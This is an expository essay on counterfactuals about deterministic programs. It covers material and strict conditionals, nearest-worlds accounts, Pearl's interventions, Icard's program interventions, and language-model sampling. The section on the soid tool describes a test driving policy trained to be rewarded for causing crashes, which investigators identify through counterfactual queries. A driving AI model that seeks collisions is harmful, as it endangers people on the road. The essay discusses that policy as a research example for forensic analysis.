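# What would a deterministic program do on another input? Logical and causal counterfactuals

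## The question and the ideas needed to state it

A counterfactual is a conditional sentence about what would have been true if something had been different, such as "If Anna had struck the match, it would have lit." Philosophers, linguists, statisticians and computer scientists all rely on such sentences, but they disagree about what makes them true. Deterministic programs are convenient for studying this disagreement because chance plays no part in them, and a reader can inspect every step of a short one. A deterministic program always returns the same output for the same input. But it receives only one input on any one occasion, so a statement about what it would have done on another input describes something that did not happen.

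Here is a program of three lines.

```
def signal(colour):
    if colour == "red": return "stop"
    if colour == "green": return "go"
```

Suppose someone runs it once, on red, and it returns "stop". Most people would accept that if it had received green, it would have returned "go". But the run included no green input and no "go" output, so nothing that happened in it corresponds to that sentence. What makes the sentence true? One candidate is logic, since anyone who reads the third line can derive the answer much as one derives a theorem. Another is causation, since the sentence seems to describe how a machine would have behaved if one of the causes acting on it had been different. A stranger sentence, "if it had returned 'go' on red, the car would have driven on", keeps the input and changes the output. Whatever explains the sentence about green may not explain this one.

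### Text, function and run

The word "program" can mean a text, a function or a run. The text, or source code, is the string of characters printed above. The function is the pairing of inputs with outputs that the text computes, here red with "stop" and green with "go". A run is a physical event in which a machine executes the text on some input at a particular place and time.

Swapping the second and third lines changes the program's text but not its function. A lookup table with two entries would also compute that function. But *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, an essay that discusses programs that choose actions, points out that one source code cannot generate two different functions from observations to actions, at least if the program halts. A run can also differ from what the text and function specify. A machine with damaged memory might print "stop" on green even though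 the third line pairs green with "go".

The sentence about green can be a claim about the function, in which case it means that signal(green) = "go". That equation contains no "would" and holds even if nobody ever runs the program. The sentence can also be a claim about the run, that is, about one machine on one afternoon. Its truth then depends on the wiring and the power supply as well as on the program's text.

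### Changing the input and changing the output

An input counterfactual states what a program would have returned had it received a different input. An output counterfactual states what would have followed had the program returned a different output on the input it did receive. Supposing that the program received green contradicts the historical fact that it received red, but is consistent with the program's text, which has a line for green. Supposing that the same text returned "go" on red contradicts a provable fact, because one can prove from the text and the input that the output is "stop".

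Writers have used the phrase "logical counterfactual" for both kinds. In agent foundations, a field that studies idealised reasoning and decision-making programs, it usually means the output kind. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* uses it for what would have happened had an agent acted differently after seeing its own source code, where the code would have to return an action that it does not in fact return. The essay argues that such a situation is logically incoherent. In the discussion below the essay, one commenter sees nothing incoherent about logical counterfactuals. "People calculate logical counterfactuals all the time", the commenter writes, giving the example of reading a program's code to work out its output on an input it has never received. That is an input counterfactual. For a fair part of the exchange that follows, the two people's claims are both true but are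 about different sentences.

### The material conditional

The natural conditional to try first is the material conditional of elementary logic, in which "A implies B" means "not A, or B". It is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. A conditional that is true merely because its antecedent (the "if" part) is false or impossible is called vacuously true.

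After a single run on red, "the input was green" is false, so every statement of the form "the input was green implies X" is true. This includes both "the input was green implies the output was stop" and "the input was green implies the output was go".

| Supposed input | Claimed output | Antecedent | Consequent | Material conditional | Counterfactual, as most people judge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
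| green | "stop" | false | true | true | false |
| green | "go" | false | false | true | true |
| green | "wait" | false | false | true | false |

In the middle row, the material conditional matches the correct answer only by accident. The material conditional about "go" would stay true even if the third line of the program were deleted, because red still arrived.

In the last two rows, the antecedent and consequent are both false, yet people judge one counterfactual true and the other false. A truth table assigns one result to each combination of truth values, so neither this connective's truth table nor any other can distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) makes this argument using the singer Janis Joplin, who would metabolise food if she were alive today but, given her views on consumerism, would not drive a Mercedes-Benz.

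Counterfactuals also differ from ordinary "if" sentences in the indicative mood. In the usual example, "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody shot him, but "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is probably false. The same difference arises with programs. An engineer who sees "stop" on a printout, and does not know which colour went in, can reasonably say that if the input was green, the machine malfunctioned. It does not follow that the machine would have malfunctioned if the input had been green.

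One repair is to require a necessary connection between antecedent and consequent. A strict conditional is true when the consequent holds in every possible situation, within some relevant range, where the antecedent holds. If the range is all the situations in which a properly working machine executes the three lines above, then green necessitates "go" but not "stop", as intended. This is close to what people mean when they say that the program's text logically implies the answer.

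The repair has a drawback. If every green situation in the range is a "go" situation, then so is every green situation in the range in which the power fails halfway, and the strict conditional licenses "if green had arrived and the power had failed, it would have returned 'go'". Real counterfactuals do not seem to stay true when conditions like this are added. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who developed the most popular rival account, took this as a refutation. Later defenders of the strict conditional reply that mentioning the power failure brings into the range situations that nobody was considering before, so the two conditionals are judged over different ranges. They can point out that the order of the sentences matters, since someone who has just talked about the power failing on green will sound odd asserting flatly that on green the program would have returned "go". The 2025 revision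 of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the debate as still very much alive.

In the discussion under *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, two participants argue over whether an equation such as signal(green) = "go" is a counterfactual. One says it is only a logical fact about the code. The other proposes that a real counterfactual can be true or false whether or not its condition is met. The material conditional "if the light is green, the program returns 'go'" fails this test because it is automatically true when the light is red. The equation passes because learning that the light was red doesn't tell us what the program returns on green. On that view, anyone who writes a program as a function of its inputs has already accepted facts about what it would do on each of them. The test shows that the equation carries information that the material conditional loses.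 It is less clear that this makes the equation a counterfactual, because many mathematical facts about green that aren't called counterfactuals are also independent of which input arrived.

### Nearest possible worlds

Nelson Goodman saw in 1947 that a counterfactual depends on background facts, and that it is hard to say which ones. A struck match lights only if it is dry and there is oxygen, so someone who says that a match would have lit if struck holds those facts fixed. They can't hold every fact fixed, because one fact is that the match did not light. With the traffic program, the speaker keeps the program's text and the fact that the machine works, and gives up "red arrived" and "stop came out". Logic alone doesn't require giving up the second, since "stop" could come out even when green arrives, for instance because of a fault. Applied here, Goodman's idea is to keep only the facts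 that would still have held if green had arrived, but he noticed that this explains one counterfactual by means of another.

Stalnaker (in 1968) and Lewis (in 1973) replaced the list of background facts with a comparison between possible worlds, a possible world being a complete way that things could have been. "If A had been the case, C would have been" is true when C holds in the A-worlds closest to the actual one. Lewis's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, makes the counterfactual true in either of two cases:

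- there is no accessible world where A is true; or
- some accessible world where A and C are both true is closer to the actual world than any accessible world where A is true and C is false.

"Accessible" here means possible in whichever sense is relevant. The definition handles the power failure easily because the closest green-worlds have electricity. Green-worlds without it, where the program returns nothing, are further away.

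Stalnaker added that there is always exactly one closest A-world, while Lewis allowed ties. For a fair coin that nobody tossed, Stalnaker's rule implies that either "it would have landed heads" or "it would have landed tails" is true, but if ties are allowed, neither has to be true. The difference matters little for a deterministic program on a named input, since the program should give the same output in all the closest worlds.

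It is hard to say how closeness should be measured. Lewis at first meant ordinary overall similarity. Kit Fine objected in 1975 with the example of President Nixon and a button that launches nuclear missiles. If Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war, yet a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the launch is far more like the actual, peaceful one. The same objection applies to the traffic program. Suppose green arrives, but a fault makes the program return "stop" and the traffic carries on almost as it really did. By overall similarity, that world looks closer to the actual one than a world where green arrives and the program returns "go", so the sentence about green comes out false.

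Lewis answered in 1979 by ranking the criteria for similarity between worlds. The most important is avoiding large and widespread violations of natural law, followed by keeping as large a region as possible in which the facts match perfectly, and then avoiding small violations of law. Approximate similarity in particular facts counts for little or nothing. The fault in the second world is an extra small violation that achieves only an approximate match, so the "go" world counts as more similar. The ranking has trouble with other cases, such as when someone declines to bet on heads, the coin lands heads, and a friend says "if you had bet, you would have won". The friend holds fixed how the coin fell, although particular facts like this should hardly matter under Lewis's ranking. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases.

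The first clause of the definition brings back vacuous truth, because it makes every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent (a "counterpossible" in philosophy) true whatever its consequent.

### Interventions in a causal model

The other standard account comes from work on causal inference, above all from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed it in *Causality* (2000). It does not need an overall measure of similarity. It starts from a structural causal model, which consists of a set of variables and an equation for each one that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and factors outside the model. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever normally determines it. In the model, this means replacing the variable's equation with the new value and leaving every other equation unchanged.

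Take a lamp with a dimmer. Let X be the dimmer's setting and Y the lamp's brightness, with the equations

X := V

Y := 10X + U

where V is the setting that someone's hand happens to choose and U is the amount by which this particular bulb is brighter or dimmer than a standard one. The sign ":=" marks a direction: the right-hand side fixes the left. One evening the setting is 3 and the brightness is 34. How bright would the lamp have been at setting 5? Pearl's procedure has three steps.

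1. **Abduction.** Use what actually happened to infer the outside factors. Here V = 3, and since 34 = 10 × 3 + U, U = 4.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation X := V with X := 5, and change nothing else.
3. **Prediction.** Compute the rest from the altered model and the inferred factors. Y = 10 × 5 + 4 = 54.

Skipping abduction and assuming a standard bulb would have given 50. The extra 4 comes from the bulb that was in the lamp that evening, which is the one the question was about. If the evidence leaves the outside factors uncertain, abduction gives a probability distribution over them, and the prediction is also a distribution.

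A causal counterfactual is evaluated by changing one variable in a causal model and updating only the variables it affects. Changing a variable therefore leaves its causes unchanged. If someone tapes over the bulb, forcing the brightness Y to 0, the dimmer setting X stays at 3, even though solving the brightness equation for X would give a different number.

This direction matters because English also allows counterfactuals that reason from effects back to causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Frank Jackson in which a friend with no wish to die sits on the edge of a roof, with no net below. We can say that if the friend had jumped, the fall would have been fatal. We can also reason backwards and say that if the friend had jumped, there would have been a net, because this friend would never have jumped without one. Similarly, someone can say that if the traffic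 program had received green, the timer feeding it would have been thirty seconds further on. An intervention on the program's input rules out that reading because it breaks the input's dependence on the timer and leaves the timer unchanged.

In a 1994 passage quoted in *Counterfactuals and Abduction* (2021), Balke and Pearl suggest that people use counterfactuals to convey general causal information that doesn't depend on the details of particular observations. That description fits the factor of 10 in the brightness equation better than it fits the 4, which abduction preserves even though it is particular to one bulb.

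The account takes its equations as given, and critics have asked what those equations mean. Some philosophers who work with these models, including Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward, read each equation as a basic counterfactual claim. If they are right, the three steps derive new counterfactuals from old ones, and Goodman's circle remains, now in the equations. A program is unusual because its text seems to supply the equation from input to output without relying on any counterfactual.

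### Why an agent would need any of this

According to causal decision theory, a rational agent should choose the act that would cause the best results on average, given what the agent thinks might happen. A deterministic agent choosing between "stop" and "go" will return only one of them on the input it has, but it has to evaluate both to compare them. It therefore has to work out what would follow from an output that its program does not return on that input.

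## A small program whose input is changed by hand

Working through a program's text with a different input is one way to find out what the program would have returned. Another is to force a variable to the new value, as a causal modeller does. For the traffic program both methods give "go" on green, but they give different answers for this program of two lines:

```
X := 0
Y := X
```

X and Y are registers, places in memory that each store a number. Their values when a run begins are the program's input, and their values when it ends are its output. Suppose a run began and ended with both registers at 0. What would Y have been if X had been 1?

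### Starting at 1 and staying at 1

Starting the program again with X = 1 makes no difference to Y. The first line overwrites the 1 with a 0, the second copies the 0, and the run ends with Y = 0.

Someone who intervenes to make X equal 1, however, has to override the first line, which would otherwise undo the change. Icard, in *From Programs to Causal Models*, worked out in 2017 how to do this for Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape and serve as the standard mathematical model of a computer. His intervention has two parts:

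1. At the very beginning, write the chosen values into the chosen variables.
2. Run the program, but ignore every attempt to write to those variables. If an instruction would change one of them, carry out the rest of the instruction and leave the variable as it is.

With X held at 1, the first line has no effect, the second line copies a 1, and the run ends with Y = 1.

| Run | X at the start | X after the first line | Y at the end |
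|---|---|---|---|
| The actual run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Started with X = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X held at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"The program received input 1" and "X was equal to 1 throughout" are therefore different suppositions. The phrase "if X had been 1" could mean either, so two people who agree on how the program works could still give opposite answers about Y.

The two suppositions also change different things. Starting with X at 1 leaves the program's text unchanged. Icard defines an intervention as a computable function that turns one program's code into another's, so holding X at 1 amounts to running a program whose first line is "X := 1". Given a text and an input, we can prove what the output is, for the altered program as well as the original. But logic doesn't settle which text and input a sentence containing "would" is about.

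In the traffic program, holding `colour` at a value has the same effect as starting with that value, because the program never writes to `colour`. The two can differ only when a program writes to its input variable, since holding the variable means ignoring those writes.

Icard also uses interventions to define direct causes. A variable A is a direct cause of a variable B if two interventions that hold every variable except B fixed, and differ only in the value they give A, can leave B with different values. By this definition, X is a direct cause of Y in the two-line program, since Y ends at 0 or 1 depending on the value at which X is held. But X's input value makes no difference to Y, because Y depends on what is in the register when the second line runs, and the input is gone by then.

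### A logic of altered programs

Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, turned this kind of intervention into a general account of conditionals. Their models consist of a program together with the starting contents of its tape, where every variable is either 0 or 1. They write "if α were true, β would be true" as [α]β. The antecedent α has to be a list of variables and values, such as "X is 1 and Z is 0", because an intervention needs to know exactly what to set. "X or Z is 1" is not allowed as an antecedent. There are two forms of conditional:

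- [α]β is true if every run of the altered program that halts ends with β true.
- ⟨α⟩β is true if some run of the altered program halts with β true.

The definitions refer to several runs because they also cover nondeterministic programs, which can proceed in more than one way from the same start. A deterministic program has at most one halting run from a given start.

In the two-line program, with both registers starting at 0, "if X were 1, Y would be 1" is true and "if X were 1, Y would be 0" is false. As material conditionals, both would be true because X is 0. The input counterfactual "if the program had started with X at 1, Y would have ended at 0" is also true, but it doesn't have the form [α]β. Stating it in this system requires a different model, in which the same program runs from a changed starting tape. The brackets stand only for interventions, and they express input counterfactuals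 exactly when the program doesn't change its input variable.

Vacuous truth arises again when the altered program never halts. A program might loop forever if X is 1 and otherwise stop at once. With X held at 1 there are no halting runs, so it is trivially true that every halting run ends with Y = 1, and also that every one ends with Y = 0. Both [α]β conditionals are therefore true, and both ⟨α⟩β conditionals are false. Someone who says a program would have returned 1 normally implies that it would have halted, so the ⟨α⟩β form is closer to the ordinary meaning. *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (Ibeling 2018) takes that form as basic.

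The logic has four axioms, in which the arrow is the material conditional.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words | Holds for |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | [α]α | If α were true, α would be true. | all programs |
| K | [α](β → γ) → ([α]β → [α]γ) | If "β implies γ" would be true under α, and β would be true under α, then γ would be true under α. | all programs |
| F | ⟨α⟩β → [α]β | If some halting run under α ends with β, every halting run under α does. | deterministic programs |
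| D | [α]β → ⟨α⟩β | If every halting run under α ends with β, some run under α does halt and end with β. | programs that always halt |

Two rules go with them. One permits ordinary propositional reasoning, and the other permits replacing a consequent with anything that follows from it. Ibeling and Icard proved that R, K and the two rules yield exactly the principles that hold for all programs. They also proved that adding F, D or both yields exactly the principles that hold for the corresponding narrower class.

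F requires that a program have at most one halting run under each intervention, which determinism guarantees. F also implies that at least one of "if α, β would be true" and "if α, β would be false" is true, as Stalnaker held for all counterfactuals. D requires at least one halting run from every starting tape and under every intervention. Even a program that always halts in ordinary use can fail to meet D, because an intervention can keep it from halting. The loop "while X is 0, set X to 1" stops after at most one round in ordinary use, but runs forever if X is held at 0. If F and D both hold, exactly one of the two opposite conditionals is true.

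### Alf, Bea and Cam

These axioms are weak compared with those of other theories of counterfactuals. The most notable omission is a principle that logicians call Cautious Monotonicity and that Pearl calls composition:

If [A](B and C), then [A and B]C.

In words, if B and C would both be true if A were, then C would still be true if A and B both were. It is hard to see at first how this could fail. On the nearest-worlds account, if B and C hold in all the closest A-worlds, then those are also the closest worlds where A and B both hold, so C holds there too. In a structural causal model, a solution of the equations that gives B the value 1 remains a solution when we set B to 1.

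Icard's counterexample is a story about three neighbours. If Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would each like to help, but neither wants to help if the other is already doing so. On learning that Alf is in trouble, each looks once to see whether the other is on the way. If not, each gets ready and goes without looking again. Let A mean that Alf is in trouble, B and C that Bea and Cam go to help, and D and E that Bea and Cam intend to. The program is:

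```
1. if A = 1 and C = 0, set D to 1
2. if A = 1 and B = 0, set E to 1
3. set B to the value of D
4. set C to the value of E
```

All five variables start at 0. The table follows the program under two interventions.

| Step | A held at 1 | A and B both held at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before line 1 | B, C, D and E are 0 | B is 1; C, D and E are 0 |
| Line 1 | C is 0, so D becomes 1 | C is 0, so D becomes 1 |
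| Line 2 | B is 0, so E becomes 1 | B is 1, so E stays 0 |
| Line 3 | B becomes 1 | B stays at 1 |
| Line 4 | C becomes 1 | C stays at 0, the value of E |

So if Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would both go, but if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going, Cam would not go. B ends at 1 in both columns, but in the left-hand column it is still 0 when line 2 runs. Holding B at 1 changes its value at that earlier moment, which interrupts the sequence of steps that would have sent Cam.

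One can object that the example depends on an ambiguity about time. "Bea goes to help" refers to the end of the story in one conditional and to the beginning in the other. If separate time-indexed variables recorded whether Bea is on her way when Cam looks and whether she goes later, the two conditionals would no longer share B and the counterexample would disappear. Ibeling and Icard accept this but reply that requiring explicit times in every conditional is too strict, and that other researchers on causal models don't require them either. They add that we often can't see the order of a program's internal steps, as with a program that generates images. A request for a cityscape might produce clouds and a blue sky, while a request for a cityscape with a blue sky might produce no clouds. A user can observe both results without knowing what happens inside the program or when.

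The reply is a good reason to study a logic without time indices. It is less convincing as a reason to think that Cautious Monotonicity fails for counterfactuals about a program whose text we have, because in that case indices cost very little. Here is the two-line program with a new name for X each time its value is set:

```
X0 := the input
X1 := 0
Y := X1
```

"If X0 had been 1, Y would have been 0" and "if X1 had been 1, Y would have been 1" are both true, and they no longer seem to be conflicting answers to the same question. Holding the register at 1 throughout means setting both X0 and X1 to 1.

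Without indices, stranger things can happen than in the story about Alf. Ibeling and Icard point out that a program can test whether someone is holding one of its variables fixed, by trying to flip the variable and checking whether the flip worked. This is a simplified version of their test:

```
Z := X
X := not X
if X = Z then Y := 1
X := not X
```

If all the variables start at 0 and nobody intervenes, X flips to 1, the third line does nothing, and X flips back. The run ends with X = 0 and Y = 0. If someone holds X at 0, the flip fails, X still equals Z, and Y becomes 1. So "if X were 0, Y would be 1" is true, even though in the actual run X was 0 at the start and end and Y stayed at 0. The intervention itself has an effect, apart from the value it gives X. On Lewis's account, a conditional with a true antecedent and a false consequent is false, because no world is closer to the actual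 world than the actual world itself.

### What an algorithm can find out

Every conditional of the form ⟨α⟩β is either true or false in a given model, but no algorithm can determine which for every program. Suppose P is an arbitrary program that doesn't use X or Y, and a new program runs P and then sets Y to 1. "If X were 1, the new program would halt with Y at 1" is true exactly when P halts, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Ibeling and Icard prove that the same holds for every conditional of this form in which α and β are consistent with each other. If a program is known to halt under the intervention, though, running the altered version shows whether the conditional is true.

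Direct causes are also hard to find in general. Icard shows that the problem of whether one variable directly causes another is semi-decidable. A search through pairs of interventions will eventually find a pair that makes a difference to the second variable if one exists, but may never end if none does.

It is easier to decide whether any program at all makes a given formula combining several conditionals true. Ibeling and Icard prove that this problem is NP-complete, like satisfiability in ordinary propositional logic. It is therefore decidable, and an algorithm can check a proposed solution quickly, although nobody knows a quick method for finding one in every case. The proof relies on the flipping test. For any consistent formula, one can build a fairly short program that tests which variables are being held fixed, then writes the values the formula requires under that intervention. The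 program works like a lookup table of counterfactuals, and an algorithm only has to search through programs of this kind. The same construction explains why the logic is so weak, because it shows that a program can combine almost any answers to conditionals with different antecedents.

This freedom has limits when the list of conditionals is infinite. Ibeling and Icard consider a function f that no program can compute, and an infinite list with one conditional for each n: if variable n were 1, variable f(n) would also be 1 and no other variable would be. For any finite part of the list, there is a program that makes it true, but no program makes the whole list true, because one could then compute f by intervening on the variables one at a time and seeing what changed.

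### When a program amounts to a set of equations

Time indices are harder to use for programs with loops, because we may not know in advance how many times a loop will set a variable. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) allows infinitely many variables, so this number need not be known. Ibeling and Icard wanted to handle questions about an unknown number of objects, such as whether a radar would miss at least one aircraft if there were more than a hundred. But they also show when a program and a structural causal model are equivalent.

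They restrict the programs in four ways:

- The program sets each variable at most once and never overwrites it.
- Holding a variable at a value that it would have had anyway changes nothing. This rules out the flipping test.
- The variables have a time order, and influence runs only from earlier ones to later ones. This rules out loops of influence like the one in the Alf program, where B affects E, E affects C, C affects D, and D affects B.
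- Under every computable intervention, every variable eventually gets a value.

They compare these programs with structural models in which each variable depends only on earlier ones and a single algorithm can compute all the equations. Their main theorem is that every program of this kind has an equivalent model of this kind, and vice versa. "Equivalent" means that the two give the same values to all variables under every computable intervention. Cautious Monotonicity is again valid for both, and so is a principle that forbids circular influence. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable remains NP-complete. *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (2020) extends the equivalence to programs that draw random numbers, using the fact that such a program runs deterministically once the sequence of draws is fixed.

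The proof converts a model into a program with a loop that computes each variable from its equation, first computing any earlier variables the equation needs. Converting a program into a model means finding an equation for each variable Y. This is done by holding all the other variables at chosen values, running the program until it writes to Y, and recording what it writes. The results for all possible values of the other variables make up the equation for Y.

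The second recipe partly answers the complaint that causal models give a circular account of counterfactuals because their equations are themselves counterfactuals. For programs in this class, each equation is a table of results that anyone can obtain by running altered versions of the text, without first judging what would have happened. But somebody still has to decide that "if X had been 1" is about the version of the program in which X is held at 1, and running that version can't justify the decision.

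### Questions about a driving program

Lawyers and engineers sometimes need to know what a real program would have done on other inputs. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents soid, a tool for answering such questions after an accident. Its main example is a crash between two self-driving cars in a simulator. The car under investigation entered a junction without the right of way while the other car was signalling a right turn. The other car went straight on, and they collided. The investigated car's behaviour is consistent with three explanations: it drove reasonably given the signal, it drove recklessly, or its program took an opportunity to cause a crash.

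An investigator using soid begins with the program's logs, which record the input that the program received at the critical moment. The investigator then specifies a range of alternative inputs, for instance "any turn signal, everything else as it was", and a behaviour, such as "the car moves". The tool runs the program symbolically, with letters in place of some of the numbers, and collects the conditions under which the program would follow each possible path. This produces a formula Π that describes everything the program can do on the chosen inputs. Let φ describe the alternative inputs, F the actual input, and β the behaviour. An automated theorem prover then checks one of two things:

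- The program *would* have shown the behaviour if (φ and not F and Π) → β is true for all values of the variables.
- It *might* have shown the behaviour if φ, not F, Π and β can all be true together.

The arrow in the "would" formula is the material conditional, which failed badly as an account of counterfactuals about the traffic program. It works here because the prover checks it for every input in the range except the actual one, which makes the result a strict conditional over those inputs. If an investigator described a range that contains no possible inputs, the formula would still be vacuously valid, whatever behaviour it specified.

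Judson and colleagues avoid several of the difficulties above by stipulation. They assume the program is deterministic. The investigator chooses a time window for the decision, so a program that would run forever counts as having failed to decide. The investigator can also "wave a magic wand" and choose inputs that could not have arisen from the moments before. The surroundings then stay frozen while the program decides. So the tool can show what the program would have decided, but not whether there would still have been a crash.

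To test the tool, they trained three versions of the driving program with different rewards. The standard version was penalized heavily for crashing and rewarded for speed, the impatient version was rewarded only for speed, and the pathological version was rewarded mainly for crashing. The tool worked from the program's code and logs, without a model of the simulated world.

| Version | Did it move? | Might another signal have kept it still? | Might another signal, with the other car somewhere nearby, have kept it still? |
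|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | yes | yes | yes |
| Impatient | yes | no | no |
| Pathological | yes | no | yes |

The factual question had the same answer for all three versions, but the answers to the two counterfactual questions distinguished them. The answers about the signal took around 8 seconds each. Letting the other car's position vary as well raised the number of paths from 3 to 19 and the time to between about 140 and 280 seconds. These are small simulated programs, and the computation required could grow quickly with larger ones. But within the method's assumptions, the answers are proofs about the program's code, whereas testing a few alternative inputs would show only what happens on those inputs.

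### Finding an input that leads elsewhere

The reverse problem is to find an input on which the program would behave in a specified way. *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on this problem. It uses 445 pairs of tasks drawn from three existing collections of Python programs. Of these pairs, 298 come from CruxEval, which has short and simple programs, 100 from HumanEval, and 47 from PythonSaga, which has the most complicated programs. In each pair, the model is given a program and an input. It must first predict exactly which lines run on that input, and then change the input so that the program reaches a particular branch that the original input missed. Running the program on the new input shows whether it reaches that branch.

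The table covers six of the 13 models tested. It gives the percentage of tasks each solved on the first attempt, for the simplest and the most complicated programs.

| Model | CruxEval: lines | CruxEval: new input | CruxEval: both | PythonSaga: lines | PythonSaga: new input | PythonSaga: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.9 | 94.3 | 87.6 | 59.6 | 91.5 | 55.3 |
| Grok-4 Reasoning | 85.6 | 93.0 | 79.9 | 55.3 | 93.6 | 51.1 |
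| GPT-5 Mini | 89.9 | 81.2 | 73.8 | 36.2 | 83.0 | 29.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4 | 72.1 | 51.0 | 6.4 | 57.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 46.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 |

The newest of these models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best systems can do now. On the complicated programs, every model in the table did better at finding a new input than at describing what happened on the old one. But the description is scored more strictly. A single wrong line makes the whole prediction wrong, while any input that reaches the required branch is accepted, and there may be many. The difference in scores therefore doesn't show that the models understood the counterfactual runs better than the actual one. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that a model can find a suitable input by changing inputs according to rules of thumb,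 without being able to follow the program's execution, which is why they recommend the joint score.

They also tried leaving out the original input and asking for any input that would reach the branch. This made the task easier. On HumanEval, for example, GPT-5 Mini went from 77% to 93%. They explain the gain by saying that the model no longer has to work out how a change to a given input carries through the program. That may be right, but the original input may instead have been a distraction. Their scoring doesn't require the new input to resemble the original, so a model that ignored the original could get full marks on both versions. Either way, the task measures whether a model can find some input with a given effect, while nearest-worlds theories concern only what happens on the inputs most similar to the actual one.

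### Causal and non-causal dependence

Icard notes that his framework "blurs the distinction between causal and non-causal counterfactuals". "If the vase had dropped, it would have broken" describes a cause and its effect. In "If the vase had been turquoise, it would have been blue", being turquoise is a way of being blue rather than a cause of it. A programmer can write both connections by setting one variable according to another, and an intervention works the same way on both.

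Icard gives a longer example in which a program first generates the number of students who come to an exam, and then whether each student brought a pencil. The number of students determines whether there is a seventh student. That is hardly a cause of the seventh student's having a pencil, but the diagram of the program's dependences represents it with the same kind of arrow as any other dependence. Icard considers this an advantage for studying ordinary language, because a sentence like "if there had been another five students, they would all have been prepared" mixes causal and logical dependence. He also doubts that people's minds draw a fundamental distinction between the two.

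The blurring is a limitation when the question is how causal and logical counterfactuals differ. Consider a one-line program that sets `blue` to 1 if `turquoise` is 1. If we hold `turquoise` at 1 and `blue` at 0, the altered program still runs, and its final values describe a vase that is turquoise but not blue, which is impossible. A vase could be dropped and not break, but we would use the same procedure to suppose that. So being able to intervene on a program is no evidence that what we are supposing could have been the case. The same is true of a variable that stores a program's own output, which we can hold at a value that the unaltered program provably never returns.

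## A language model given a different prompt

Someone gives a language model the prompt x and it answers y. What would it have answered to another prompt, x*? If the model is a deterministic program, this is an input counterfactual like the one about the traffic program on green, and the obvious way to find the answer is to run the model on x*. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, calls this the simple semantics. In his example, a model was asked for its favourite colour and replied "Blue". We can't go back and change the question, but on the simple semantics we can ask the model for its favourite food now and treat its reply as what it would have said then.

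Beckers says everyone accepts this for a model set to behave deterministically. The disagreement is about models that draw their words at random, as most do in ordinary use.

### How a model draws a word

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, a neural network reads the prompt and the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The scores become probabilities, and a separate piece of code, the sampler, picks one token according to them. That token is added to the text, and the cycle repeats until the sampler picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

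A setting called the temperature, written τ, controls how the scores s become probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

Two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1 would have 0.55 and 0.45 at temperature 2, and 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5. As τ approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. The formula is undefined at 0, so at "temperature 0" the software takes the highest-scoring token each time, and the model becomes a function from prompts to answers.

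At higher temperatures the computer is usually still deterministic. It gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a procedure that starts from a number called the seed and computes a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. The seed might come from the clock, another program or a line in the source code. A sampled run is therefore a deterministic run of a program with two inputs, the prompt and the seed, and the user usually supplies only the prompt.

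This suggests keeping the seed, changing the prompt and running the program again. The answer then depends on how the sampler uses its random numbers. One standard method puts the tokens in a fixed order and assigns each one a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 equal in length to its probability. The random number generator supplies a number u, and the sampler returns the token whose stretch contains u. Here is a case with three tokens and u = 0.35.

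| Token | Probability under x | Stretch under x | Probability under x* | Stretch under x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amber | 0.30 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.36 | 0 to 0.36 |
| blue | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.36 to 0.90 |
| coral | 0.30 | 0.70 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 to 1 |

Under x the sampler returns "blue". The new prompt raises the probability of both "blue" and "amber", and that of "blue" by a larger factor, but with the same u the sampler returns "amber". If the vocabulary had listed "blue" first, a u of 0.35 would have given "blue" under both prompts.

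### Keeping the noise

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) proposed a sampler without this defect in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, as did Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), independently, in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*. Both groups treat token sampling as a structural causal model in which the random numbers are the outside factors, which stay fixed when something else changes.

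Their sampler uses a technique called the Gumbel-max trick. For each token i, it draws a separate noise value gᵢ from the Gumbel distribution, under which the probability of a value below z is exp(−exp(−z)). It then returns the token with the largest value of

log pᵢ + gᵢ

This picks each token with exactly the right probability. If every token has an alarm clock that rings after a random time, and token i's clock rings at rate pᵢ, then token i's clock rings first with probability pᵢ, because the rates add up to 1. The formula expresses these ringing times in logarithms, with the largest value belonging to the token whose clock rings first.

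The sampler also has a property called counterfactual stability. If the probabilities change but the noise stays the same, another token can replace the observed one only if its probability was multiplied by a larger factor than the observed token's. In the example above, the probability of "blue" was multiplied by 1.35 and that of "amber" by 1.2, so "amber" could not have replaced "blue".

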